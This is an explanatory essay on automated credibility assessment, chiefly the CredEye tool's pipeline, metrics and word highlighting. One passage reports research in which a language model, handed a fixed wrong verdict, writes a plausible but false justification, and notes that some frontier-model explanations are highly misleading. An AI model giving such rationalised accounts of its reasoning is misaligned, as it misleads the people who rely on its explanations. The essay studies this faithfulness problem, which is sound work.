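# Explaining automated credibility verdicts: evidence, highlighted words and what they reveal about the classifier

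## What a credibility assessor does and what it means to explain one

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether factual statements are true. Journalists do this by hand, and a single claim can take them from several hours to days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). An automated system typically takes a claim written in ordinary text, looks for evidence (text from elsewhere that bears on the claim), and gives a verdict of true or false. To support the verdict, some systems also display a credibility score (the estimated probability that the claim is true), snippets from the articles they found, and highlights of words marked as important to the result. CredEye, a web tool that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany presented in 2018, shows all of these. *Credibility Analysis of Textual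 Claims with Explainable Evidence* (Popat, 2019), the doctoral thesis behind CredEye, uses "credibility" rather than "truth" because fully objective truth is often elusive.

One of the thesis's examples is the claim "The use of solar panels drains the sun of energy". It comes from National Report, a satirical website, which on 21 May 2014 ran a story about a "Wyoming Institute of Technology" and its discovery of "forced photovoltaic drainage". Snopes, which has checked rumours since 1994, debunked the story within days. PolitiFact's *Claim that solar panels drain the sun's energy is satire, not science* reports that the institute existed only as a website. PolitiFact also emailed a solar energy expert at Stanford to be safe, and gave the claim its lowest rating, Pants on Fire. KSJ Tracker, a science-journalism blog at MIT, took the story at face value in *Solar panels drain sun's energy,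 experts warn!* and had to add an embarrassed note when readers wrote in.

An automated assessor begins by sending the claim to a search engine. For the claim that solar panels drain the sun's energy, the results might include the National Report story, blogs that repeat it, and rebuttals such as IFLScience's *No, Solar Panels Will Not Drain The Sun's Energy*, which explains that the sun gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone collects it. The software then estimates each article's stance, meaning whether it supports or refutes the claim.

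The software also weighs each article by source trustworthiness, a number for how often the website has supported true claims and refuted false ones. Simply counting articles would be a mistake, since people may copy a joke more often than they correct it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the National Report story and a blog that repeats it each yield a 0.9 probability that the claim is true, and the IFLScience article yields 0.1. The plain average is 0.63, so the verdict is "true". If the three websites have trustworthiness values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted average is 0.32 and the verdict becomes "false".

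### The field before 2017

Apart from checking by hand, the older line of work was "truth discovery". *Assessing the Credibility of Claims on the Web* (Popat, 2017) describes its usual input as a subject-predicate-object triple, such as (Obama, born in, Kenya), together with rival values that other sources give for the doubtful slot, such as Hawaii. Many of these algorithms pick the values that trusted sources favour, raise the trust scores of the sources that gave those values, and repeat until the scores settle. This suits the upkeep of a database of birthplaces but does little for the claim that solar panels drain the sun. That claim can be forced into a triple, but sources disagree about whether the panels drain anything, and do not offer rival values for what they drain.

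Another group of methods classified posts as rumour or fact using signals such as retweets and likes, which exist only on particular platforms. Others used only the wording of the claim. Guo and colleagues object that surface patterns cannot expose well-presented misinformation, and the solar claim, ten sober words long, is a fair example. Most of these systems returned a label without reasons.

The first system that Popat and colleagues built, in 2016, scored the language of the articles found for a claim, on the theory that people report true claims in neutral prose and false ones in sensational prose. It also used each website's popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness. Both choices caused problems. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, has a PageRank (Google's measure of how well linked a site is) of 7 out of 10. Reputable outlets often deny false claims in measured prose, and a style-based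 score counts those denials in the claim's favour. The 2017 version used stance detection to address this. Written explanations took longer. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was presented as the first study of how to generate them automatically from a claim's context.

### From words to a probability

Popat's stance classifier and language classifier are both logistic regressions, a standard method to which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, devote a chapter. The stance classifier sees a text as a "bag of words": a list of how often each word occurs, with the order thrown away. Counting pairs of adjacent words as well restores a little of the order. Each word or pair is a feature, and training gives each feature a weight, which is the same for every text. Take the PolitiFact sentence "It's not true that solar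 panels drain the sun's energy" and some made-up weights, where positive means "supports the claim":

| Feature | Count | Feature weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| not | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| not true | 1 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| solar | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A feature's contribution is its weight times its value in this text. If a snippet contained "not true" twice, the weight for that pair would stay the same and its contribution would double. Here the contributions add up to −1.5, and a constant that the model adds to every text, say +0.1, brings the total to −1.4. This total is the log-odds. Raising *e* to the power −1.4 gives odds of about 0.25, or one to four, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^1.4), or about 0.20, that the sentence supports the claim.

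Training looks for the weights that make the known labels most probable. This easily goes wrong with many features (the 2016 system had more than ten thousand), because a rare word that happens to occur in one false story can get a large weight by chance. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. An L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to zero reduces the L1 penalty by 0.1 but the L2 penalty by only 0.01, so L1 pushes many weights to exactly zero while L2 leaves them small.

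If "hoax" and "fake" nearly always appear together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other. When words are coloured by their weights, a reader who sees only "hoax" in colour may wrongly conclude that "fake" is uninformative.

### Where the labels come from, and how to score the result

Sites such as Snopes give verdicts on claims, but nobody has labelled every article on the web. Distant supervision gets around this by giving each claim's label to every article found for it. Because the solar claim is false, the satire, the rebuttal and any stray page about panel prices all become training examples of "false". Popat applied 4,856 claim labels to 133,272 articles this way, about 27 articles per claim. Some of those labels are bound to be meaningless, and the method relies on the noise averaging out.

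Popat split the claims into ten parts, trained the system on nine and tested it on the tenth, rotating until every claim had been tested once (ten-fold cross-validation). The split has to be by claim, because if one solar article were in training and another in the test, the model could do well by recognising the topic.

The choice of accuracy measure matters because 73.7% of the Snopes claims are false. A program that always answers "false" therefore has 73.69% accuracy, while Popat's 2016 system had 71.96%, partly because Popat weighted mistakes on true claims 2.8 times as heavily as mistakes on false ones in training. Macro-averaged accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones, corrects for the imbalance. It is 50% for the constant answer and 73.10% for the system. Truth-discovery methods, which Popat adapted to the same claims, scored between 54% and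 66%, though they were never meant for free text.

F1 is twice the product of precision (the share of "false" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of false claims that the system catches), divided by their sum. It does not help much here, because always answering "false" gets a precision of 0.74, perfect recall and an F1 of 0.85 on false claims, while the real system's F1 is 0.79.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, regardless of the cut-off between true and false. If two true claims score 0.8 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5, and the constant answer also gets 0.5. The 2016 system reached 0.80.

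### Why anyone wanted more than a verdict

A system that is wrong on a quarter or more of its claims will sometimes label a false claim true, such as the claim that solar panels drain the sun. If it shows only "true, 0.63", a reader can accept or reject the verdict but can't check its basis. If it also shows that the score rests on a snippet from National Report, a reader can look up the site, discount the evidence or send the developers a specific complaint. Even a correct verdict may not persuade people without reasons. Guo and colleagues note that merely calling something false often fails to convince and can sometimes entrench the belief, and they think the need for reasons is greater still when the judge is opaque software. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) gives trustworthiness and effectiveness as the motives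 for justifying verdicts. Professional fact-checkers and lawmakers have since added their own demands.

### Three questions an explanation may answer

"Explain the verdict" can mean several things. A reader may want to know why the claim is false. If the claim is that solar panels drain the sun, the answer is that the sun radiates at the same rate with or without panels. The reader may instead want to know why the model gave that verdict, and the answer would then cover weights, contributions and source trustworthiness. Or the reader may only want to know whether to rely on the verdict this time.

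Explaining why a claim is false is different from explaining how the software scored it. The IFLScience passage explains why the claim is false even if the software found it after computing the score and never used it. Guo and colleagues call a display of retrieved evidence a "rather weak baseline" for a justification, since it leaves out how the system got from the evidence to the verdict. A complete list of contributions to the score explains how the software reached it, but not the physics that makes the claim false.

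Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize the distinction in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Let *f* be the function from inputs to correct labels, *g* the model's function from inputs to predictions, and *z* an indicator that equals 1 wherever *f* and *g* differ. Understanding the subject means approximating *f*, understanding the model means approximating *g*, and knowing when to rely on the model means approximating *z*. They found that every quantitative measure in 32 earlier user studies corresponded to one of these three.

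Their main result is theoretical. Most explanations derive from *g*, and unless the reader has some intuition about the task, they can improve the reader's grasp of *g* but not of *f* or *z*. A person who doesn't know what the sun is gains nothing from learning that "not true" contributed −1.7. Their experiments do not test the theorem directly, but the results are consistent with it. People agreed with the model more often when the researchers had removed their intuitions about the task, and also when the explanation matched the intuitions they had.

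A correct verdict is also weak evidence of correct reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tests language models on scientific claims that all misrepresent a study, so a model that always answered "Incorrect" would score perfectly. The evaluation therefore checks separately whether the model reached the verdict by the same reasoning as the human expert and, if not, whether the study still supports the model's reasoning.

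### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two because they worry about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, a judge who reads a sensible account of why a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend may act on reasons that the model never used.

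Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, produced such explanations on purpose. Devasier gave real-world claims and evidence to LLaDA-8B, a language model that can fill in the parts of its output in any order, then fixed a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification. One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but contained no dates. Given the verdict "refuted", the model wrote that the date was wrong and that the confirmation took place on September 26. This plausible-sounding justification cannot be the reason for the verdict, because Devasier set the verdict before the model wrote it.

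The model wrote a justification for the wrong verdict in 56% of cases and one that contradicted it in the other 44%. The set-up is artificial and covers one fairly small model, but in ordinary runs the same model's verdict was also fixed within the first few steps, well before the justification was finished. It is less clear how far this applies to stronger models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers do, on average, help others predict their behaviour, and that about 7% of explanations from frontier models and 15% from small ones are highly misleading.

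An explanation is useful if it helps a person do what they are trying to do, which for a fact-checking tool usually means accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this utility and treats it as separate from the other two dimensions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring it by showing readers an answer with its justification and testing whether they can tell if the answer is correct. Right and wrong answers are weighted equally, so a justification gets no credit for making every answer look right.

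An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They therefore reject user performance as a test of faithfulness. They also reject human ratings of explanations, since anyone who could tell that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, and would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

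## CredEye: from a typed claim to a score, snippets and coloured words

Users type a claim into a text box on CredEye's web page. Popat and three colleagues presented the tool at the Web Conference in Lyon in April 2018. In the accompanying paper, *CredEye* (2018), they write that the snippets make its verdicts "transparent and interpretable". Most of the scoring method comes from *Where the Truth Lies* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017).

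### A quick lookup, then a web search

Before it retrieves any articles, CredEye checks whether a knowledge base (a store of facts) can settle the claim. It tries to reduce the claim to a subject, a verb and an object. For "Obama was born in Kenya" it sends the query "obama+born" to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns a fact as well as a list of links for such queries. Bing's answer isn't Kenya, so the verdict is false, and CredEye doesn't need the later stages.

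Claims like "The use of solar panels drains the sun of energy" have no such ready answer. CredEye searches Bing for the text of the claim and collects the articles it returns. The user can search the entire web or restrict the search to news websites, popular American or British ones, or social media.

The setting can affect the verdict a good deal. Popat and colleagues tested the 2017 model on 1,566 Snopes claims, each with at least three articles on sites such as Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Its macro-averaged accuracy was 76.50% with those articles alone and 84.78% with articles from the whole web, including social media.

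### Cutting out the relevant passages

Most of a typical article has little to do with the claim, so CredEye cuts each article into overlapping snippets. In the 2017 model, these are up to four consecutive sentences long. CredEye then drops any snippet that contains too small a share of the claim's words and pairs of adjacent words. Popat and colleagues tried minimum shares from 20% to 80% on data set aside for tuning, and 40% worked best.

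The solar claim, for example, has eight distinct words and nine distinct pairs. Suppose the overlap is the share of these 17 items that recur in the snippet, and "Sun's" counts as "sun". For this claim, the 2017 model returned a four-sentence passage that begins "Solar panels do not suck up the Sun's rays of photons." That sentence contains five of the words and two of the pairs ("solar panels" and "the sun"), or 41%, so it would only just pass. The full passage also contains "energy" and "of energy", which raises the overlap to 53%. Its last sentence, on how panels and wind turbines do not divert energy from other systems, would score 24% alone and fail. A relevant sentence has a better chance of passing as part of a longer snippet.

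If none of an article's snippets pass, the model does not use the article. The searches for the 2017 paper returned 133,272 articles, but only 80,421 of them, about 17 per claim, contained a snippet with a stance on the claim.

### Stance: does the passage read like a debunking?

A classifier then estimates how likely each remaining snippet is to support the claim and how likely it is to refute it. The classifier is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, and its features are single words and word pairs. Popat and colleagues trained it on the analysis sections of fact-checking sites, using texts that confirm a claim as examples of "support" and texts that debunk one as examples of "refute".

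CredEye's features exclude proper names, because names such as "obama", "trump" and "iphone" appear so often in articles about hoaxes that the classifier would otherwise learn to treat them as signs of a hoax. As in the 2016 system, training penalizes mistakes on the rarer "support" examples more heavily.

The features that count most towards "refute" are "rumor", "hoax", "fake", "satirical" and "not true", as one would expect. The ones for "support" are stranger. "Accurate" makes sense, but "coverage" and "now live" look like standard text from news websites, and it is hard to see what "marital" has to do with truth. Perhaps texts that confirm something have no special vocabulary, so the classifier picked up whatever happened to be more common in them.

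The classifier's accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation was 76.69%. If the test data had the usual Snopes proportions, always answering "refute" would be right about 74% of the time, so the classifier did only slightly better than that. The extra penalty complicates the comparison because it trades some overall accuracy for more correct answers on "support" cases.

CredEye uses the claim's text for the lookup, the search and the overlap, and later to colour matching words on the screen, but the classifier's stance probabilities depend only on the words in the snippet. So the classifier in effect estimates whether a passage is written like a debunking. This works as long as the claim itself is what people debunk.

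The claim "The story that solar panels drain the sun is a hoax" is true, but CredEye would probably call it false. The search would return much the same rebuttals as before, full of words like "hoax" and "satirical", and the classifier would give them high refute probabilities even though they support the claim.

Support is similarly indirect. For the claim that a man lived at a Paris airport between 1988 and 2006, the 2017 model gave the verdict "true" and showed a short biography of Mehran Karimi Nasseri, an Iranian refugee who lived in a terminal at Charles de Gaulle. The biography doesn't mention any rumour. It probably counted as support because it has no debunking vocabulary.

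The model ranks an article's snippets by multiplying each one's overlap by the larger of its support and refute probabilities. For example, with invented numbers, a snippet with an overlap of 0.53 and a refute probability of 0.9 gets 0.48, so it ranks above one with an overlap of 0.41 and a refute probability of 0.95, which gets 0.39. The article's two stance scores are the average support probability and the average refute probability of its top five snippets.

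### Style: a score for each article

Another logistic regression, this time with an L1 penalty, combines the two stance scores with the article's writing style. Its output is the probability that the claim is true, judging by this article alone. The style features come from published word lists. Popat and colleagues use each word's normalized frequency, meaning how often it occurs relative to the length of the text, and give examples such as these:

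| Word list | Example |
|---|---|
| Factive verbs | revealed |
| Assertive verbs | claim |
| Hedges | may have |
| Report verbs | denied |
| Implicatives | murdered |
| Subjectivity and bias | fantastic |
| Discourse markers | therefore |

Several of these lists capture how firmly the writer commits to a statement. "Revealed" presents what follows as a fact, "claim" leaves it open, and "may have" makes it tentative. "Murdered" implies an intention that "killed" does not. The lists keep the 2016 system's hypothesis that neutral prose is a sign of a true claim. The developers trained this classifier by distant supervision, with labels from Snopes.

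The stance scores do not fully fix the 2016 system's trouble with calm denials, because a logistic regression adds up the contributions of stance and style. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong refutation contributes −2.0 to the log-odds that the claim is true and neutral style contributes +0.8, for a total of −1.2 and a probability of 0.23. If the same refutation appeared in a sensational article with a style contribution of −0.8, the total would be −2.8 and the probability 0.06, so the sensational rebuttal would count more heavily against the claim than the neutral one. The model cannot treat sober prose as a reason to believe the article's own position, so the stance scores usually have to outweigh the style of a good rebuttal.

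### Weighing the sources

CredEye next looks up how far to trust each website. The formula for the trustworthiness of a source *s* is:

tw(*s*) = (articles from *s* that support true claims + articles from *s* that refute false claims) / (all articles from *s*)

If a website has 20 articles in the training data, of which 5 support true claims and 9 refute false ones, its trustworthiness is 14/20, or 0.7. The developers computed these values in advance from the Snopes data. The stance classifier labels each article as supporting or refuting a claim, so its errors carry over into the trustworthiness values.

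The values can also be quite noisy. The 80,421 usable articles in the 2017 data came from 23,260 websites, an average of about 3.5 each, and a website with a single article can only get 0 or 1. The extremes of the ranking look mostly sensible. Wikipedia, CNN and Al Jazeera rank among the most trustworthy sites, and The Onion, Weekly World News and the satirical Daily Currant rank among the least. But the bottom group also includes fox6now.com, the site of an ordinary television station in Milwaukee.

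CredEye gives a website that doesn't appear in the training data a default trustworthiness of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the 2017 experiments. The lower default may penalise Snopes itself. Popat and colleagues removed Snopes pages from the search results for the 2017 data, because a model trained on pages containing the answer would learn nothing useful. If CredEye's trustworthiness values come from the same data and nobody added Snopes by hand, a Snopes article gets the same weight as one from an unknown blog.

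The credibility score is the average of the article scores, weighted by trustworthiness:

credibility score = sum of (trustworthiness × article score) / sum of trustworthiness

Here is an example with three articles:

| Article | Article score | Trustworthiness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | 1.5 | 0.47 |

The credibility score is 0.47/1.5, or 0.31, so the verdict is false. A plain average would be 0.50, the threshold between the two verdicts.

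Now suppose that article A is on a website that CredEye has no data for. Its trustworthiness drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the products add up to 0.31 and the weights to 0.7, and the score rises to 0.44. The verdict is now a close call, although the article's text is the same. With the 2017 default trustworthiness of 0.5, the score would be 0.35.

If all the websites are unknown, they have the same weight, and the formula gives the plain average again. Low trustworthiness only makes an article count for less, so when The Onion supports a claim, CredEye doesn't treat that as evidence against the claim, although one might reasonably do so.

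### What appears on the screen

Two bars at the top of the results show the overall assessment, green for true and red for false. Below them are snippets from the articles, each with three numbers: the article's credibility score, its stance score and the trustworthiness of its source. There are also buttons for feedback.

CredEye colours some of the words in the snippets. Yellow marks words that also occur in the claim, green marks words that raise credibility, and red marks words that lower it. The green and red words come from the stance classifier's features and from lists of subjective and emotional language. Darker shades mean larger feature weights, which are not the same as how much each word contributed to this verdict.

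The developers demonstrated the system on two claims. For the solar panel claim they searched the entire web, and CredEye gave the verdict "false". The red words included "fake", "satirical website" and "supposed". A reader who sees these in context learns that the story came from a satirical site.

The other claim, "Italy misses the next football world cup", was true at the time, as Italy had failed to qualify for the 2018 tournament. With the search set to all news websites, CredEye gave the verdict "true". The green words included "follow", "keep" and "games", and the developers add that the absence of biased words also helped. It is much harder to learn anything from the green words here. "Games", for example, might appear in any article about football, including one reporting that Italy had qualified. The word "next" also makes the claim's truth depend on the date, which CredEye can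 take into account only through the articles the search happens to return.

From each article, CredEye shows the snippet most closely related to the claim, provided that its support or refute score is above a threshold and it agrees with the overall verdict. If the verdict is "false", the reader sees passages that refute the claim, and articles that only support it contribute no snippets.

This also means that readers may not be able to reproduce the credibility score from what is on the screen. In the example above, article B, with its score of 0.9, would probably yield no snippet. A reader working from A and C alone would get 0.38/1.4, or 0.27, instead of 0.31. The gap is small here, but it would be larger if the hidden article came from a trusted website. Readers most need the opposing passages when the verdict is wrong, but CredEye doesn't show them.

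### How accurate it is

The developers trained CredEye on about 5,000 claims from Snopes, with 30 web articles for each. They compared three designs. One is the pipeline just described. Another is a conditional random field (CRF), a model that learns the weights for style, stance and source trustworthiness together instead of one after another. The third is a neural network of a type called a bidirectional LSTM, which processes text word by word in both directions. The figures below come from ten-fold cross-validation:

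| Design | Macro-averaged accuracy (%) | Accuracy on true claims (%) | Accuracy on false claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 82.00 | 83.20 | 80.78 |
| CRF | 80.00 | 71.26 | 88.74 |
| LSTM | 78.09 | 77.90 | 78.27 |

CredEye uses the pipeline, although which design is best depends on the measure. In the 2017 paper, the CRF has higher overall accuracy than the pipeline (84.02% against 81.39%) because it does very well on false claims, and most Snopes claims are false. Popat and colleagues explain that training a CRF maximizes overall accuracy, which favours the larger class, and that this persisted even when they penalized errors on true claims more heavily. The developers attribute the neural network's lower score to limited training data, and note that labelled examples are usually scarce in work on misinformation.

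The pipeline is about 82% accurate on both true and false claims, but its "false" verdicts on Snopes claims are more reliable than its "true" ones because only about 26% of those claims are true. Out of 1,000 such claims, 263 would be true, and the pipeline would correctly label about 219 of them as true. It would also label about 142 of the 737 false claims as true. So only about 61% of its "true" verdicts would be correct, compared with about 93% of its "false" verdicts. People who use CredEye to check the sort of rumour that Snopes investigates should therefore trust a red bar much more than a green one.

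In other tests in the 2017 paper, the method's accuracy rises with the number of articles per claim and levels off at about 15. Popat and colleagues also report good results for obscure claims with as few as three articles.

They then trained the model on Snopes and tested it on Wikipedia's lists of proven hoaxes and fictitious people, using queries such as the person's name followed by "exists". The model got 88% of 100 hoaxes and 82.14% of 57 fictitious people right. This is some evidence that it works outside Snopes, but every claim in the test was false, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 100%.

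Newly invented claims are harder to assess because there is little to retrieve. For these, the 2017 model had an extra component that measured how fast supporting and refuting articles accumulated. Popat and colleagues tested it on 439 claims with known dates of origin, adding each day's search results for 30 days. With it, the model reached a macro-averaged accuracy of about 80% within four to five days. Simply counting the supporting and refuting articles did worst. CredEye's pipeline does not include the component, so its verdict depends on what the search returns on the day.

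### What the developers say it cannot do

The developers give two main limitations, one of which is that CredEye has no detailed grasp of a claim's scope or tone. Their example is "the US Civil War ended slavery world-wide". The claim has seven words and six pairs of adjacent words, and a sentence such as "The US Civil War ended slavery in 1865" matches all of them except "world-wide" and the pair that contains it, an overlap of 85%. A search would find plenty of sober articles along these lines on trustworthy websites, but few that refute the claim by addressing "world-wide", the one word that makes it false.

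The other limitation is retrieval. If the search engine returns too little evidence, or the wrong kind, the later stages cannot correct this.

### Similar systems, and whether the demo still works

ClaimBuster, a system from the same period as CredEye, was meant to become a complete fact-checking system. Its developers began building it in December 2014. Its paper, *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, concentrates on finding the statements that are worth checking, a choice that CredEye leaves to the user.

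ClaimVerif, from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, is much closer to CredEye. It also takes a typed claim, searches the web and returns a verdict with snippets, in 10 to 80 seconds. In *ClaimVerif*, Zhi, Sun and colleagues object to two parts of the 2017 model. Word overlap misses passages that make the same point in different words, so they compare numerical representations of the claim and the snippets instead. They also found that computing trustworthiness from the stance classifier's output amplifies the classifier's mistakes, so they use Web of Trust, a service that bases its website ratings partly on user reviews.

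ClaimVerif uses word lists much like CredEye's, so CredEye's developers are wrong to say that it ignores language style. They are more justified in saying that it gives no explanation at the level of words. Its screen shows the verdict, a confidence figure and the snippets with their sources, but no coloured words and no sub-scores for each article.

Zhi and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.25% for ClaimVerif and 81.39% for the 2017 model on a test set of 105 claims. The 81.39% is identical to the figure that Popat and colleagues had published for 4,856 claims, and the 76.69% for the stance classifier also matches their published figure. Zhi and colleagues seem to have copied these numbers instead of running the older model on their own claims. If so, the comparison doesn't show which system is better. Even at face value, the difference is about four of the 105 claims.

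More recent tools have kept the general layout. *Veracity* (2025) has a language model rate a claim from 0% to 100% and shows the sources next to the model's written reasoning. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025), a tool for checking machine-generated text, lets the user tick or untick each piece of evidence and recomputes the score. CredEye's weights are fixed, so a user who distrusts a source can see the number next to it but can't find out what the score would be without it. In the three-article example, removing A would raise the score from 0.31 to 0.48.

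It is unclear whether CredEye still works. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Web Credibility Analysis* page invites visitors to try the demo, but CredEye used Bing's public search interface to find articles. Microsoft retired that interface on 11 August 2025 and said it would shut down all existing instances. Unless someone has connected CredEye to a different search engine, it can no longer retrieve evidence. Switching should be feasible, since Popat and colleagues used Google in their experiments and noted that any other search engine would do.

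## What CredEye's score and coloured words can and cannot show

In a logistic regression, the log-odds for a text are exactly the sum of the features' contributions plus the constant. In the earlier PolitiFact example, "not" and "true" together contribute −1.5, so removing them would raise the log-odds from −1.4 to +0.1 and the probability from 0.20 to 0.52. Because the sum is exact, a list of contributions is guaranteed to be faithful to the classifier, unlike a language model's written justification.

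The contributions add up exactly in log-odds but not in probabilities. The same −1.5 would lower a text's log-odds from −3 to −4.5, but its probability only from 0.05 to 0.01. So a tool can accurately report that a phrase contributed −1.5 to the log-odds, but it can't assign the phrase a fixed number of percentage points.

CredEye's stance classifier adds up contributions for each snippet, and its credibility classifier, which combines stance with style, adds them up for each article. A word's colour could show its true share of either sum. The final credibility score is a weighted average of the articles' probabilities, so it does not break down into words in the same way.

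### Weight and contribution

CredEye's developers describe the green and red words as the ones that contribute most to the overall score, but they base the shade on feature weights. People often treat the two as the same thing. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), for example, describes a linear model's weight as the number that quantifies a feature's contribution. This is fine as a description of the model in general, but it can mislead a reader about a particular text. Here are some invented weights for one snippet, where negative means "refutes the claim":

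| Word | Feature weight | Count in the snippet | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| hoax | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| rumor | −0.6 | 3 | −1.8 |
| fake | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the shade follows the weight, "hoax" is twice as dark as "rumor", although "rumor" did more to lower this snippet's score.

The difference can be larger for the style features, because their values are frequencies relative to the length of the article. If "fantastic" has a weight of −40, one occurrence contributes −0.4 in a 100-word post and −0.04 in a 1,000-word article, but the word would have the same shade in both.

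In a linear model, a missing word contributes exactly zero to the score. The developers say that the absence of biased words helped the claim about Italy and the World Cup. This can only mean that no biased words lowered the score set by the constant and the other features. That is a fair point about the model, but CredEye cannot show it by colouring words.

Colouring words by their contribution would be an easy improvement, though word pairs complicate it. In the PolitiFact example, "true" has a weight of +0.5 and the pair "not true" has −1.7, so a display that coloured each feature separately would make "true" both green and red. A sensible display would colour the whole phrase by its total of −1.5. CredEye highlights both single words and pairs, but its developers don't explain what happens when they overlap.

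### Words that occur together

Suppose that "hoax" and "fake" always occur together, the same number of times, and that the data call for a combined weight of −2. The classifier could split this in many ways:

| Weight of "hoax" | Weight of "fake" | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | +1 | 4 | 10 |

Each text gets the same score under all four rows. The L1 penalty rules out the last row, but it is the same for the other three and for any other split in which the signs agree. Which one the software returns depends on details such as the order in which it updates the features. Colouring by contribution does not help, because the contributions split the same way.

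Real words rarely coincide this perfectly. When they nearly do, the data determine which word gets more weight, but the difference may depend on only a handful of articles.

CredEye's stance classifier uses an L2 penalty, which has a single best solution that splits weight equally between identical features. This causes a milder problem when features overlap. The words that count most towards "refute" include both "fake" and "fake news", and every occurrence of "fake news" contains "fake". The classifier spreads the weight of one cue over several features, so each gets a paler colour than it would alone. A dark shade may therefore mean that a word is a strong cue, or only that few other features overlap with it.

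CredEye's support and refute probabilities seem to come from one two-class logistic regression. If so, they always add up to 1, and so do their averages over an article's snippets. The L1-penalized credibility classifier uses both averages as features. It could put a weight of +4 on support and 0 on refute, 0 on support and −4 on refute, or +2 on support and −2 on refute. With the constant adjusted, each article would get the same score in all three cases. It would therefore be meaningless to ask whether CredEye gives more weight to supporting or refuting evidence.

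Weights also depend on which other features the developers included. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu and vaccination. People at high risk, such as the very old, are presumably more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without a feature for old age may link vaccination to a higher risk of flu, while a model with one may link it to a lower risk. CredEye's stance classifier leaves out all proper names, for good reasons, but some of the weight that "obama" would have had may have gone to words that often appear near it.

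A feature's weight can even have the opposite sign to the feature's own relationship with the outcome. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a linguistic study, encountered this problem in its own regressions and calls it statistical suppression. In an ordinary linear regression with two standardized predictors, the second predictor's coefficient is (*r*₂ − *r*₁₂*r*₁)/(1 − *r*₁₂²), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If *r*₁ = 0.5, *r*₂ = 0.1 and *r*₁₂ = 0.3, the coefficient is −0.05/0.91, or about −0.05, although the second predictor is positively correlated with the outcome.

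The variance inflation factor, the usual warning sign for correlated predictors, would be 1.10 in this example, too low to cause concern. It was also 1.10 for the pair of predictors in the study. The arithmetic is a little different for logistic regression, but the same thing can happen, so a word that is slightly more common in articles about true claims could come out red.

### A heavy weight on an uninformative word

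In the extreme case, a feature has no relationship with the outcome at all and still gets a large weight. Suppose that some websites have a menu with a "Rumor archive" link on every page, and that the software collects the menu along with the article. Leaving word pairs aside, the counts might look like this:

| Text | "rumor" | "archive" | "rumor" minus "archive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking, with menu | 2 | 1 | 1 |
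| Debunking, no menu | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confirmation, with menu | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confirmation, no menu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Archive" occurs in one of the two debunkings and one of the two confirmations, so on its own it does not help tell them apart. "Rumor" helps, but a text with one "rumor" could be either kind. The difference between the two words' counts separates the texts perfectly. The best classifier therefore gives the words equal and opposite weights, and CredEye would colour "archive" green and "rumor" red, in equally dark shades.

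Statisticians call a feature like "archive" a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) describe the simplest case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI is short for explainable AI), following earlier work by Haufe. A signal *z* is −1 or 1 and equals the label. The first feature is the signal plus noise, *x*₁ = *z* + *η*, and the second is the noise alone, *x*₂ = *η*. The weights +1 and −1 recover the label exactly, since *z* + *η* − *η* = *z*. A model with only *x*₂ would do no better than chance.

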